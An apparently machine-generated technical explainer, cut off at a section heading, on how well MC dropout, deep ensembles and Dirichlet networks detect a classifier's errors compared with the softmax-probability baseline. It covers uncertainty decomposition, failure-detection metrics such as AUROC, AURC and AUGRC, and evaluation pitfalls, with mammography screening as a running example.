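# MC dropout, deep ensembles and Dirichlet networks: their costs, their accuracy and how well they detect a classifier's errors

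## What is failure detection, and why is a classifier's own probability the method to beat?

Failure detection means using a score to separate a classifier's wrong predictions from its correct ones. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of K classes, such as "normal" or "suspicious" for an X-ray image. If it can flag its likely errors, it can pass those cases to a person or a better system. Researchers also call the task failure prediction or misclassification detection. MC dropout, deep ensembles and Dirichlet networks provide such warnings by changing a neural network's design, its training or the way it runs. They compete mainly with a much simpler score, the probability that an ordinary network already gives its chosen class.

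For example, in German breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could also use software from the company Vara. The software scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). It tagged the 56.7% of examinations that scored below a low threshold as "normal". About 1.5% scored above a high threshold, which triggered an alert if the radiologist had seen nothing wrong. The software left the remaining 42% or so untagged because their scores were not decisive.

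Radiologists still read the 262,055 examinations tagged "normal" and found 45 cancers among them. If the clinics had relied on the tag alone, those 45 would have been silent failures, which are wrong predictions not flagged by the score. The true number may be higher, since the count excludes any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Referral can make a mediocre classifier useful. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a simulation on past screening data. At two sites that had supplied no training data, an earlier Vara system caught 84.6% of the cancers when it decided every case, against 87.2% for a single radiologist. When the system decided only the cases with decisive scores and left the others to the radiologist, the combination caught 2.6 percentage points more cancers than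 the radiologist alone and also cleared slightly more of the healthy women. Vara funded the study, and the simulation assumed that radiologists would follow every decisive score.

### From softmax to a rejection rule

A neural network classifier ends in K raw numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are positive and sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the classifier picks the first class. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 raises that class's probability to 0.936. Because the exponential grows quickly, modest differences between logits are enough to produce probabilities close to one.

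A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is correct. The user sets a rejection threshold, accepts each prediction whose score reaches it and refers the others. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call a classifier combined with a score and a threshold a selective classifier. Coverage is the share of predictions the user accepts. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers the error rate among the accepted predictions.

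Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest softmax probability as the score. In the three-class example above, this maximum softmax probability is 0.665. The network already produces this probability, so using it requires no extra training and almost no extra computation.

### Why an overconfident network can still rank its errors

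The maximum softmax probability is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is correct, but it tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its wrong predictions had an average probability of 80%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average was 91%. Still, a randomly chosen correct prediction on CIFAR-10 had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This percentage is the failure AUROC, one of several ways to grade a confidence score.

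The two findings are compatible because how well a threshold can separate errors from correct predictions depends only on the order of the scores. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker showed this in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), using two simulated models that make identical predictions. The first model's confidence equals its true chance p of being right. The second model's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1p, so it never falls below 0.9. Over 10,000 simulated cases, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both had a failure AUROC of 0.82, because the formula changes the scores but not their order. A clinic that would set its threshold at 0.5 for the first model could set it at 0.95 for the second and refer the same patients.

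Real networks behave similarly. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 held-out images but classified only 92.4% of them correctly. On the 10,000 test images it made 708 errors. Rejecting the 1,000 predictions with the lowest maximum softmax probability removed 425 of these errors and cut the error rate among the accepted predictions from 7.1% to 3.1%. The other 283 errors were silent failures. At 50% coverage, only 8 errors were accepted. A perfect confidence score would have placed all 708 errors among the 1,000 rejected predictions, so the baseline leaves plenty of room for improvement, at least in this single training run.

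Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence with little computation by dividing all logits by one constant, the temperature. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends it as simple and often the most effective option. Scaling doesn't change the chosen class. With two classes, it doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence either, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits.

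With more classes the ranking can change, although Bernhardt and colleagues, among others, treat it as fixed. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a counterexample with four classes. Image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, while image B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the others, so A ranks first. At a temperature of 0.3 the top probability becomes 0.59 for A and 0.77 for B. B's top probability rises more because none of its other classes has a probability close to it. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such reorderings are too rare to matter much, so improving a network's calibration will usually leave its failure detection about as good as before.

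*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that the baseline uses only the logits and ignores the much richer internal features from which the network computes them. But using more information does not necessarily improve the ranking of errors. When Gogulapati combined the softmax scores with a measure of how far an image's features lay from those typical of its predicted class, the failure AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881, though the distance measure was crude. In a much larger comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found that the maximum softmax probability performed best overall. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also reports that elaborate alternatives rarely beat baselines of this kind. We therefore need evidence that a method requiring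 several times as much computation catches errors the softmax probability would miss.

### Failure detection, calibration and out-of-distribution detection

Papers often justify a confidence score by its results on a related task, such as calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Calibration describes groups of predictions and doesn't show whether any single one is right. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for failure detection because they are all the same.

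Out-of-distribution detection aims to flag inputs from outside the training distribution, often from a class the model never saw, whether or not the model's prediction is correct. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate how this differs from failure detection with an imaginary classifier of apes and bears. If the classifier correctly labels an ape of a breed absent from the training images, an out-of-distribution detector may be scored as correct for flagging the image, but there is no error to catch, and referring the image to a person would waste their time. If the classifier labels an ordinary bear, much like those in the training images, as an ape, a failure detector should flag the image, while an out-of-distribution detector is scored as correct for letting it pass. Both detectors should flag a photograph of a house number, because "ape" and "bear" are both wrong.

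People can disagree about whether the unfamiliar breed of ape in the first image counts as an outlier, but the classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers who want to catch a classifier's errors should test for errors directly. Bernhardt and colleagues' experiments on medical images support this argument, because methods previously shown to improve calibration or out-of-distribution detection did not reliably find more errors.

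### Two sources of uncertainty

A low maximum softmax probability indicates that a prediction is doubtful but does not show why. If a scan is too blurred for any expert to read, the uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. If the scan is sharp but shows a rare tumour with few examples in the training set, the uncertainty is epistemic. It reflects what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the boundary between the two depends on the choice of model and inputs. For instance, a shadow that is ambiguous from one angle may be clear once the model also receives a second view.

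The usual way to tell the two apart requires several predictions for the same input, from networks that all fit the training data but differ in their weights. Call these predictions p₁, …, p_M and their average p̄. Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For a single network, entropy adds little to the baseline. With two classes, it ranks inputs in the same order as the baseline, and on Gogulapati's ten-class test set the correlation between the two rankings rounded to 1.000.

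With several predictions, the total splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The first part, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty within the individual predictions and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, the mutual information between the class and the network's weights, grows as the predictions diverge and estimates epistemic uncertainty. In practice, one computes it by subtracting the first part from the total. The table applies the formula to three pairs of two-class predictions, with each pair averaging to (0.5, 0.5).

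| Two predictions | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The total entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 nats in every row. In the first row, both predictions give each class a probability of 0.5, so each also has an entropy of 0.693 and the mutual information is zero. In the second row, each prediction has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The maximum softmax probability of the average prediction is 0.5 in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish them.

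Failure detection may not need this distinction. If the two classes really are equally likely for the input in the first row, half of all predictions on such inputs will be wrong, and they should be referred. Mutual information is zero for these inputs, so using it alone as the warning signal would mean accepting these predictions before all others. The distinction is more useful for choosing which new examples to label, because labels help where the model has had too little training data and do little where the data are noisy. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) nonetheless reports that mutual information has been successful in detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs.

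The two predictions in the third row favour opposite classes, yet the mutual information is only 0.020 because each favours its class only slightly, which suggests a weakness in the measure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists more formal objections, including that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. It recommends splitting the variance of each class instead of the entropy, which gives 0.09 of aleatoric and 0.16 of epistemic variance for the second row.

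Either way, the uncertainty values are calculated from the model's predictions, so the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are accurate only if those predictions vary by the right amount and in the right way. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a sufficient condition, which is that the spread of the predictions matches the real spread of class probabilities among inputs the model does not distinguish. Expected entropy then equals the average true noise across those inputs.

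### The three methods

MC dropout runs one network many times on the same input, switching off randomly chosen units each time, and averages the predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, called its members, that started training from different random weights. A Dirichlet network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities, so one run is enough to represent their spread.

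The methods differ in what they require from the user, as the descriptions by Bernhardt and colleagues and by Gillis and Trappenberg show. In the table, a forward pass is one run of an input through a network.

| Method | Retraining | Architecture | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | Unchanged | One |
| MC dropout | None if the network already trained with dropout | Must contain dropout layers | Many |
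| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | Unchanged | One per member |
| Dirichlet network | Usually yes, with a different training objective | Output gives Dirichlet parameters; some versions add a density model | One |

The "usually" in the last row allows for variants that attach a small Dirichlet model to a finished network. Apart from these add-ons, each of the three methods can change the classifier's predicted class as well as its confidence, and so can change which errors there are to detect.

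## How can methods be compared when each one changes the errors to be detected?

Each method can change which inputs the network gets wrong, so each method's confidence score may be tested on a different set of errors. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that the usual detection scores of different models are not directly comparable. Out-of-distribution detection mostly avoids this problem, because whether an image comes from outside the training data doesn't depend on the model.

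When a method changes which errors a network makes, a worse network can look better. Suppose an ordinary network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and has a failure AUROC of 0.80. An altered network makes the same ten errors and ten new ones, and it gives the new errors the lowest confidence. If nothing else changes, an old error still ranks below a correct prediction 80% of the time and a new error always does, so the failure AUROC rises to 0.90 even though accuracy falls to 80%. A user who refers the ten least confident predictions to a person catches only the new errors. The ten old errors go undetected, as many as if the user had accepted every prediction of the ordinary network.

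Jaeger and colleagues make the same point with three imaginary classifiers of apes and bears. All three have identical confidence scores but make different errors, so their failure AUROCs differ widely, and the least accurate classifier has the highest.

### Five ways to grade a confidence score

Failure AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction that a score puts in the right order, with ties counting half. It is also the area under the curve that plots the share of correct predictions the user accepts (the true positive rate) against the share of wrong predictions the user accepts (the false positive rate) at every possible threshold. Some researchers treat errors as the positive class, which gives the same area.

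The false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate is a single point on this curve. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) set the threshold so that the user accepts 95% of the correct predictions. With maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, 47.5% of their CIFAR-10 network's errors were also accepted. Bernhardt and colleagues fix the true positive rate at 80%, so a fifth of the correct predictions raise false alarms.

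In the precision-recall area for errors, precision is the share of rejected predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that the user rejects. A random score has an area roughly equal to the error rate, so the area tends to grow as a network gets worse. For the softmax baseline, Corbière and colleagues report an area of 45.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.0% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, even though failure AUROC was lower on CIFAR-100 (85.7% against 91.5%). Jaeger and colleagues note that the area is typically largest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) found that models differed in this area by about as much as they differed in classification performance, which makes it hard to tell better detection from a higher error rate.

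AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, combines accuracy and ranking. To compute it, sort N predictions from most to least confident and let Rₖ be the error rate among the first k. Then

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It divides the number of accepted errors by all N inputs instead of by the k accepted ones. If a user accepts 10 of 100 predictions and one of them is wrong, the error rate among accepted predictions is 10%, but the rate of silent failures among all inputs is 1%. AUGRC averages this second rate over all levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues show that it depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

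AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

To see why, draw two inputs at random and set the threshold at the second one's score. The first input is a silent failure if its prediction is wrong and its score is above the threshold. The first prediction is wrong and the second is correct with probability acc × (1 − acc), and in that case the wrong one has the higher score with probability 1 − failure AUROC. Both are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and in that case the first has the higher score half the time.

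A perfect ranking leaves only the last term, ½(1 − acc)², because a user who accepts nearly everything must accept some errors. A random ranking gives ½(1 − acc). *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that the formula matched its own experiments to within 0.00001. It also points out that two scores for the same classifier have the same accuracy, so AUGRC and failure AUROC always put them in the same order. AUGRC adds information only when accuracy differs, as it can with MC dropout, deep ensembles and Dirichlet networks.

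| Metric | Better when | Depends directly on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | Higher | No |
| False positive rate at a fixed true positive rate | Lower | No |
| Precision-recall area for errors | Higher | Yes, and tends to rise with the error rate |
| AURC | Lower | Yes |
| AUGRC | Lower | Yes |

"No" in the last column means that duplicating every error in the test set would leave the metric unchanged. Accuracy can still affect the metric indirectly by changing which errors the classifier makes, as in the opening example.

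Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, the traditional measures for probabilistic predictions, are less suitable because they combine ranking with calibration and apply only to scores that are probabilities. For example, Bernhardt and colleagues' two simulated models would get different Brier scores even though they rank their predictions identically.

### When the best detector lets the most errors through

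The table shows the AUGRC formula applied to three classifiers. The last column is AUGRC multiplied by 10,000, which gives the number of silent failures per 10,000 inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC | Silent failures per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.0140 | 140 |
| B | 92% | 0.88 | 0.0120 | 120 |
| C | 87% | 0.93 | 0.0164 | 164 |

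For classifier A, the calculation is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014. Classifier C is the best at telling its errors from its correct predictions, but it has the most silent failures because it makes more errors. It would need a failure AUROC of about 0.951 to match A. Classifier B has the fewest silent failures, even though its failure AUROC is the lowest.

For a classifier like A, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC about as much as raising failure AUROC by two points. This ratio comes from giving every level of coverage equal weight, including levels that no clinic would use. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the range when an application rules out the rest.

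### Fixed classifiers or one joint score?

Bernhardt and colleagues wanted to test whether a method improves confidence scores, apart from any gain in accuracy, so they used the same architecture and regularisation across methods wherever possible. They trained all their networks with dropout but used it at test time only for MC dropout. Earlier studies had often compared MC dropout with a baseline trained without dropout, so any difference could have come from training with dropout or from the confidence score.

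Bernhardt and colleagues also avoid risk-coverage curves, reporting failure AUROC and the false positive rate instead. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve will be lower even if both detect their errors equally well. The researchers worry that readers would mistake this gain in accuracy for better confidence scores.

These controls equalise the training, but the methods can still make different errors. Averaging several predictions can change the predicted class, and in Bernhardt and colleagues' experiments the ensembles classified better than single networks on all six datasets. The ensembles' failure AUROC was therefore measured on a different set of errors, possibly one that is harder to detect. If an ensemble mainly corrects low-confidence errors that a threshold would have caught anyway, its failure AUROC could fall even though fewer errors get past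 the threshold.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that preventing errors and detecting them are both ways to avoid silent failures. An ensemble that gets more answers right therefore helps, even if it ranks the remaining errors no better. Reporting accuracy next to failure AUROC shows the trade-off but not how to weigh one against the other, so they recommend a single score that reflects both, and chose AURC.

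The two groups also treat the baseline differently, so a method could pass one group's test and fail the other's. Jaeger and colleagues also keep the architecture and most of the training the same, but they use validation data to decide whether to train the baseline network with dropout. They therefore test whether MC dropout beats the better of the two baselines, while Bernhardt and colleagues test whether switching dropout on at test time improves a network that already has it.

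Papers disagree about how much harm failure AUROC does in practice. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that the metric implicitly encourages researchers to design methods that reduce accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) replies that critics rely on the unlikely assumption that a network's predictions can change while its confidence scores stay the same. It also argues that a network with a failure AUROC of 1 has better uncertainty estimates than a more accurate network with a lower failure AUROC. Across 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between failure AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03. The classifier with the highest failure AUROC was also the fourth most accurate.

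This is good evidence that failure AUROC is not systematically higher for weak classifiers. But a correlation across hundreds of unrelated networks can't rule out that a particular method raises its failure AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. The result also means that a classifier's accuracy can hardly be inferred from its failure AUROC, so a reader needs both numbers.

Recent papers still use different metrics. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) reports accuracy beside failure AUROC and the false positive rate because a weak classifier may make errors that are easy to detect. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), which pairs a large network with a small one, uses AURC but acknowledges that this metric does not separate accuracy from the quality of the uncertainty estimates. It also reports the coverage achievable with accuracy above a fixed level, which is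 closer to the choice a clinic would face.

The joint score is the better guide for choosing among MC dropout, an ensemble and a Dirichlet network, because the user is affected by every undetected error. The ranking metrics help explain the result. If a paper reports accuracy and failure AUROC, the reader can calculate AUGRC from them.

### How ConfidNet and MC dropout changed places

ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues proposed, shows how much the choice of metric can matter. They trained a classifier, froze it, and then trained a second network on its internal features to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. With K classes, a prediction must be correct if that probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K. The true class is unknown at test time, so the second network has to estimate this probability from the image.

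In the original experiments, ConfidNet had a slightly higher failure AUROC than MC dropout on both CIFAR-10 (92.12% against 92.08%) and CIFAR-100 (86.28% against 86.09%). On CIFAR-10, its lead in precision-recall area was larger (49.9% against 46.4%). Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison, and the table gives their averages over five training runs, along with AUGRC values from Traub and colleagues, who used the same benchmark. MC dropout's confidence score here is the maximum of the averaged softmax probabilities.

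| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100, MC dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 | 53.1 |

ConfidNet again has the higher failure AUROC on both datasets, but MC dropout has the lower AURC and AUGRC. ConfidNet doesn't change the classifier's predictions, while averaging over many dropout runs corrects some of them. On CIFAR-100, MC dropout therefore makes about 200 fewer errors on the 9,000 test images. Averaged over all levels of coverage, MC dropout leaves about 480 errors undetected, compared with about 520 for ConfidNet.

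The reversal is convincing on CIFAR-100 but slight on CIFAR-10, and it depends partly on the choice of confidence score. Corbière and colleagues scored MC dropout by its predictive entropy. When Jaeger and colleagues did the same, MC dropout's AURC was 5.43 on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than ConfidNet's, and 72.4 on CIFAR-100, barely better. Most of MC dropout's lead on CIFAR-100 therefore depended on both the extra accuracy and the simpler score.

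### Does AURC give too much weight to a few errors?

Two years after Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC, a group that again included Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert proposed replacing it with AUGRC. They objected to how AURC weights errors made with high confidence. Such an error counts towards Rₖ at almost every level of coverage, even when the user has accepted only a few predictions. If one of the first two predictions is wrong, the error rate is 50%.

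Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the exact weight of each error in AURC in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If a share G of all predictions have lower confidence than a given error, that error's weight is −ln(1 − G). These weights average one over all predictions, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident errors and less on low-confidence ones. In AUGRC, the weight is G when the test set is large.

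| Share of predictions with lower confidence | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 |

An error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts nearly seven times as much as one at the median under AURC, and about twice as much under AUGRC. AURC weights the top of the ranking so heavily that moving an error from first place to second lowers the score more than moving it from the middle to the bottom.

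For example, suppose two confidence scores, P and Q, each rank 20 predictions from most to least confident, and two of the predictions are wrong. P ranks one error first and the other last, while Q ranks them tenth and eleventh. Both scores have a failure AUROC of 0.5 and, by the formula, an AUGRC of 0.05, but AURC is 0.182 for P and 0.072 for Q. A user who refers only the least confident prediction would catch an error with P but not with Q. Q is better for a user who accepts only the nine most confident predictions, because none of those nine is wrong. Traub and colleagues construct another case in which AURC improves even though accuracy and failure AUROC both get worse.

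The same thing happened on real data. Deep Gamblers trains a classifier with an extra output for withholding a prediction. On CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than MC dropout with predictive entropy and ranked errors better, yet MC dropout had the better AURC. Among 13 confidence scores, MC dropout with entropy came fifth by AURC and Deep Gamblers eighth, but by AUGRC Deep Gamblers came third and MC dropout with entropy seventh.

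A few images caused the difference. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors, and four of them produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues looked at both methods' most confident errors and found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. In such cases, AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels.

Traub and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate among accepted predictions is the right measure for a patient whose result a clinic has already accepted, but they object to averaging it over all thresholds. If a system accepts only its most confident predictions, only errors among those predictions matter. Zhou and colleagues still treat AURC as the leading metric and fine-tune networks to minimise it directly. Rabanser and Papernot observe that a higher failure AUROC does not guarantee a better accuracy-coverage curve, as P and Q illustrate. For a general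 comparison, however, AUGRC is safer because it cannot get worse when accuracy or failure AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of Traub and colleagues' six datasets.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, rescales AURC to try to remove the effect of accuracy. A perfect ranking then scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The rescaled metric still gives heavy weight to confident errors. The same rescaling turns AUGRC into 2 × (1 − failure AUROC), so the rescaled AUGRC measures the same thing as failure AUROC.

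### Rounding can handicap the baseline

Even a well-chosen metric gives a misleading result if rounding has erased the differences between scores. Computers usually store softmax probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1. In a two-class problem, the larger probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the other by about 17. All such predictions have the same confidence, although their logits differ.

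Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and the baseline got worse. They then found that the standard 32-bit setting also worsened results, especially for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows their results for this network on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 98.8%.

| Precision | Probabilities rounded to 1 | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
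|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

The network and its errors were the same at 32 and 64 bits, but the failure AUROC differed by nine percentage points. A new method whose scores avoid this rounding could therefore seem to beat the baseline without detecting errors any better. In a smaller convolutional network, only 1.5% of the probabilities were rounded to 1 at 32 bits, and the failure AUROC did not change. The risk is therefore greatest for accurate, highly confident networks. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a temperature before applying softmax.

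Tied scores also cause errors in the code that calculates AURC. Jaeger and colleagues found and corrected two such faults in published implementations. One implementation ranked tied predictions in an arbitrary order, which added noise. Another let the error rate drop to zero beyond the last threshold, which favoured methods with many ties at the top. Gogulapati avoids the arbitrary ranking by using the expected error rate over all possible orders of the tied predictions.

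### Errors with different costs

All five metrics weight all errors equally, but in breast cancer screening, overlooking a tumour is usually worse than recalling a healthy woman. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that AURC cannot reflect such differences. If two systems have errors at the same places in their rankings, they have the same AURC, even if one makes its most harmful error with high confidence and the other with low confidence. AURC can even give the more harmful system the better score. The proof covers any metric that depends only on the order of correct and wrong predictions, so it also applies to failure AUROC and AUGRC. AUGRC can be adapted by adding up the harm from accepted errors instead of counting them, but the simple formula relating it to accuracy and failure AUROC then no longer holds.

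The method with the best average over all thresholds can also differ from the one that does best at the threshold someone actually uses. *One Score, Two Decisions* tested two scores for matching names in a text to database entries. In one experiment, one score did better over the whole curve, but the other was 8.2 percentage points better at the 10% operating point. Neither difference was statistically clear.

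*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to systems with two scores, one for ordinary errors and one for out-of-distribution inputs. The extended measure uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding the second score can never make the result worse. The paper calls the result an optimistic bound. A hospital would have to choose its thresholds before seeing the correct answers and might not do as well.

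*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends judging methods mainly by their usefulness for at least two kinds of decision, such as whether to refer a case and whether to act when the two possible errors are not equally serious. It treats likelihood, Brier and calibration scores as secondary. In its tests on choosing the top k cases, the rank correlation between models' Brier scores and their usefulness was 0.63 on a banking dataset and −0.16 on a heart disease dataset. A metric designed for the decision reached 0.62 and 0.24, so even that metric was only a weak guide to the best model for heart disease.

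## How does MC dropout estimate uncertainty, and what limits it?

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units while a network trains, which helps to prevent overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training, running the network many times on the same input and measuring how much its predictions vary. The method is called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout because it estimates uncertainty by random sampling. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the variation approximates Bayesian uncertainty about the network's weights. Other researchers dispute that, and some doubt that the variation shows where a network lacks knowledge.

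### From a training method to a set of predictions

During training, the computer draws a random mask for each example, with a 0 or a 1 for every unit. An entry is 0 with probability r, the dropout rate, and a unit with a 0 outputs nothing for that example. As Gal and Ghahramani explain, implementations often divide what remains by 1 − r to keep the average output the same. (Their own formulas use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so p = 1 − r.)

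Normally, dropout ends with training, and the finished network uses all its units in a single forward pass. MC dropout replaces that pass with the following procedure:

1. Keep dropout on and draw a new random mask.
2. Run the input through the masked network and record the class probabilities.
3. Repeat until there are T predictions, p₁, …, p_T.
4. Average them: p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ.
5. Predict the class with the highest average probability and compute a confidence score from the T predictions.

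For example, suppose two units in the last layer of a two-class network determine the gap between the two logits. They contribute 3 and −1 for input A, and 1 and 1 for input B. Without dropout, the gap is 2 for both inputs, so both get a softmax probability of 0.88. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely, and dividing by 0.5 doubles the contributions of the units that remain.

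| Units left on | Input A: gap and probability | Input B: gap and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4, 0.98 | 4, 0.98 |
| First only | 6, 1.00 | 2, 0.88 |
| Second only | −2, 0.12 | 2, 0.88 |
| Neither | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.50 |
| Average probability | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The softmax baseline cannot separate the two inputs. MC dropout gives A lower confidence than B because one unit raises the score of A's predicted class and the other lowers it. This helps detect failures only if inputs like A are wrong more often than inputs like B.

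### Which score to compute from the passes

The simplest score is the mean maximum probability, the largest entry of the average p̄. The maximum has to be taken after averaging. Averaging the highest probability from each pass would give A a confidence of 0.84, because it ignores that the other class had the highest probability in one pass. Predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information are computed as defined earlier, with the T passes as the set of predictions.

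| Score | Input A | Input B | Less certain input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum probability | 0.65 | 0.81 | A |
| Predictive entropy | 0.648 | 0.485 | A |
| Expected entropy | 0.291 | 0.378 | B |
| Mutual information | 0.356 | 0.106 | A |

Expected entropy reverses the order because it leaves out the disagreement between passes. Mutual information depends most on dropout. At a dropout rate of zero, all passes are identical, so mutual information is zero for every input and the mean maximum probability is the softmax baseline.

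Corbière and colleagues criticise predictive entropy because it ignores which class has which probability. If the first class is the true one, a prediction of (0.65, 0.35) is correct and (0.35, 0.65) is wrong, yet both have the same entropy. They also have the same maximum probability, 0.65, and no score based only on the shape of the distribution can separate them. The example therefore supports using other information, as their ConfidNet does, more than it supports choosing one of the scores above over another.

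A second example from the same paper, more specific to entropy, compares two images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The network misclassified one and classified the other correctly, but MC dropout gave them almost identical entropies of 0.787 and 0.786. The ordinary maximum softmax probability was 0.596 for the error and 0.816 for the correct prediction. With more than two classes, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Probabilities of (0.60, 0.40, 0) and (0.78, 0.11, 0.11) have nearly the same entropy, 0.67 and 0.68, although the highest probability is much larger in the second prediction.

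In Jaeger and colleagues' results, described earlier, the mean maximum probability also did better than predictive entropy for MC dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Corbière and colleagues used entropy as the score and found that MC dropout improved little on the softmax baseline. Failure AUROC rose in five of their six settings, by at most 0.55 percentage points. On SVHN, it fell from 93.20% to 92.85%, and the share of errors accepted at a 95% true positive rate rose from 31.3% to 36.6%.

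### The Bayesian argument

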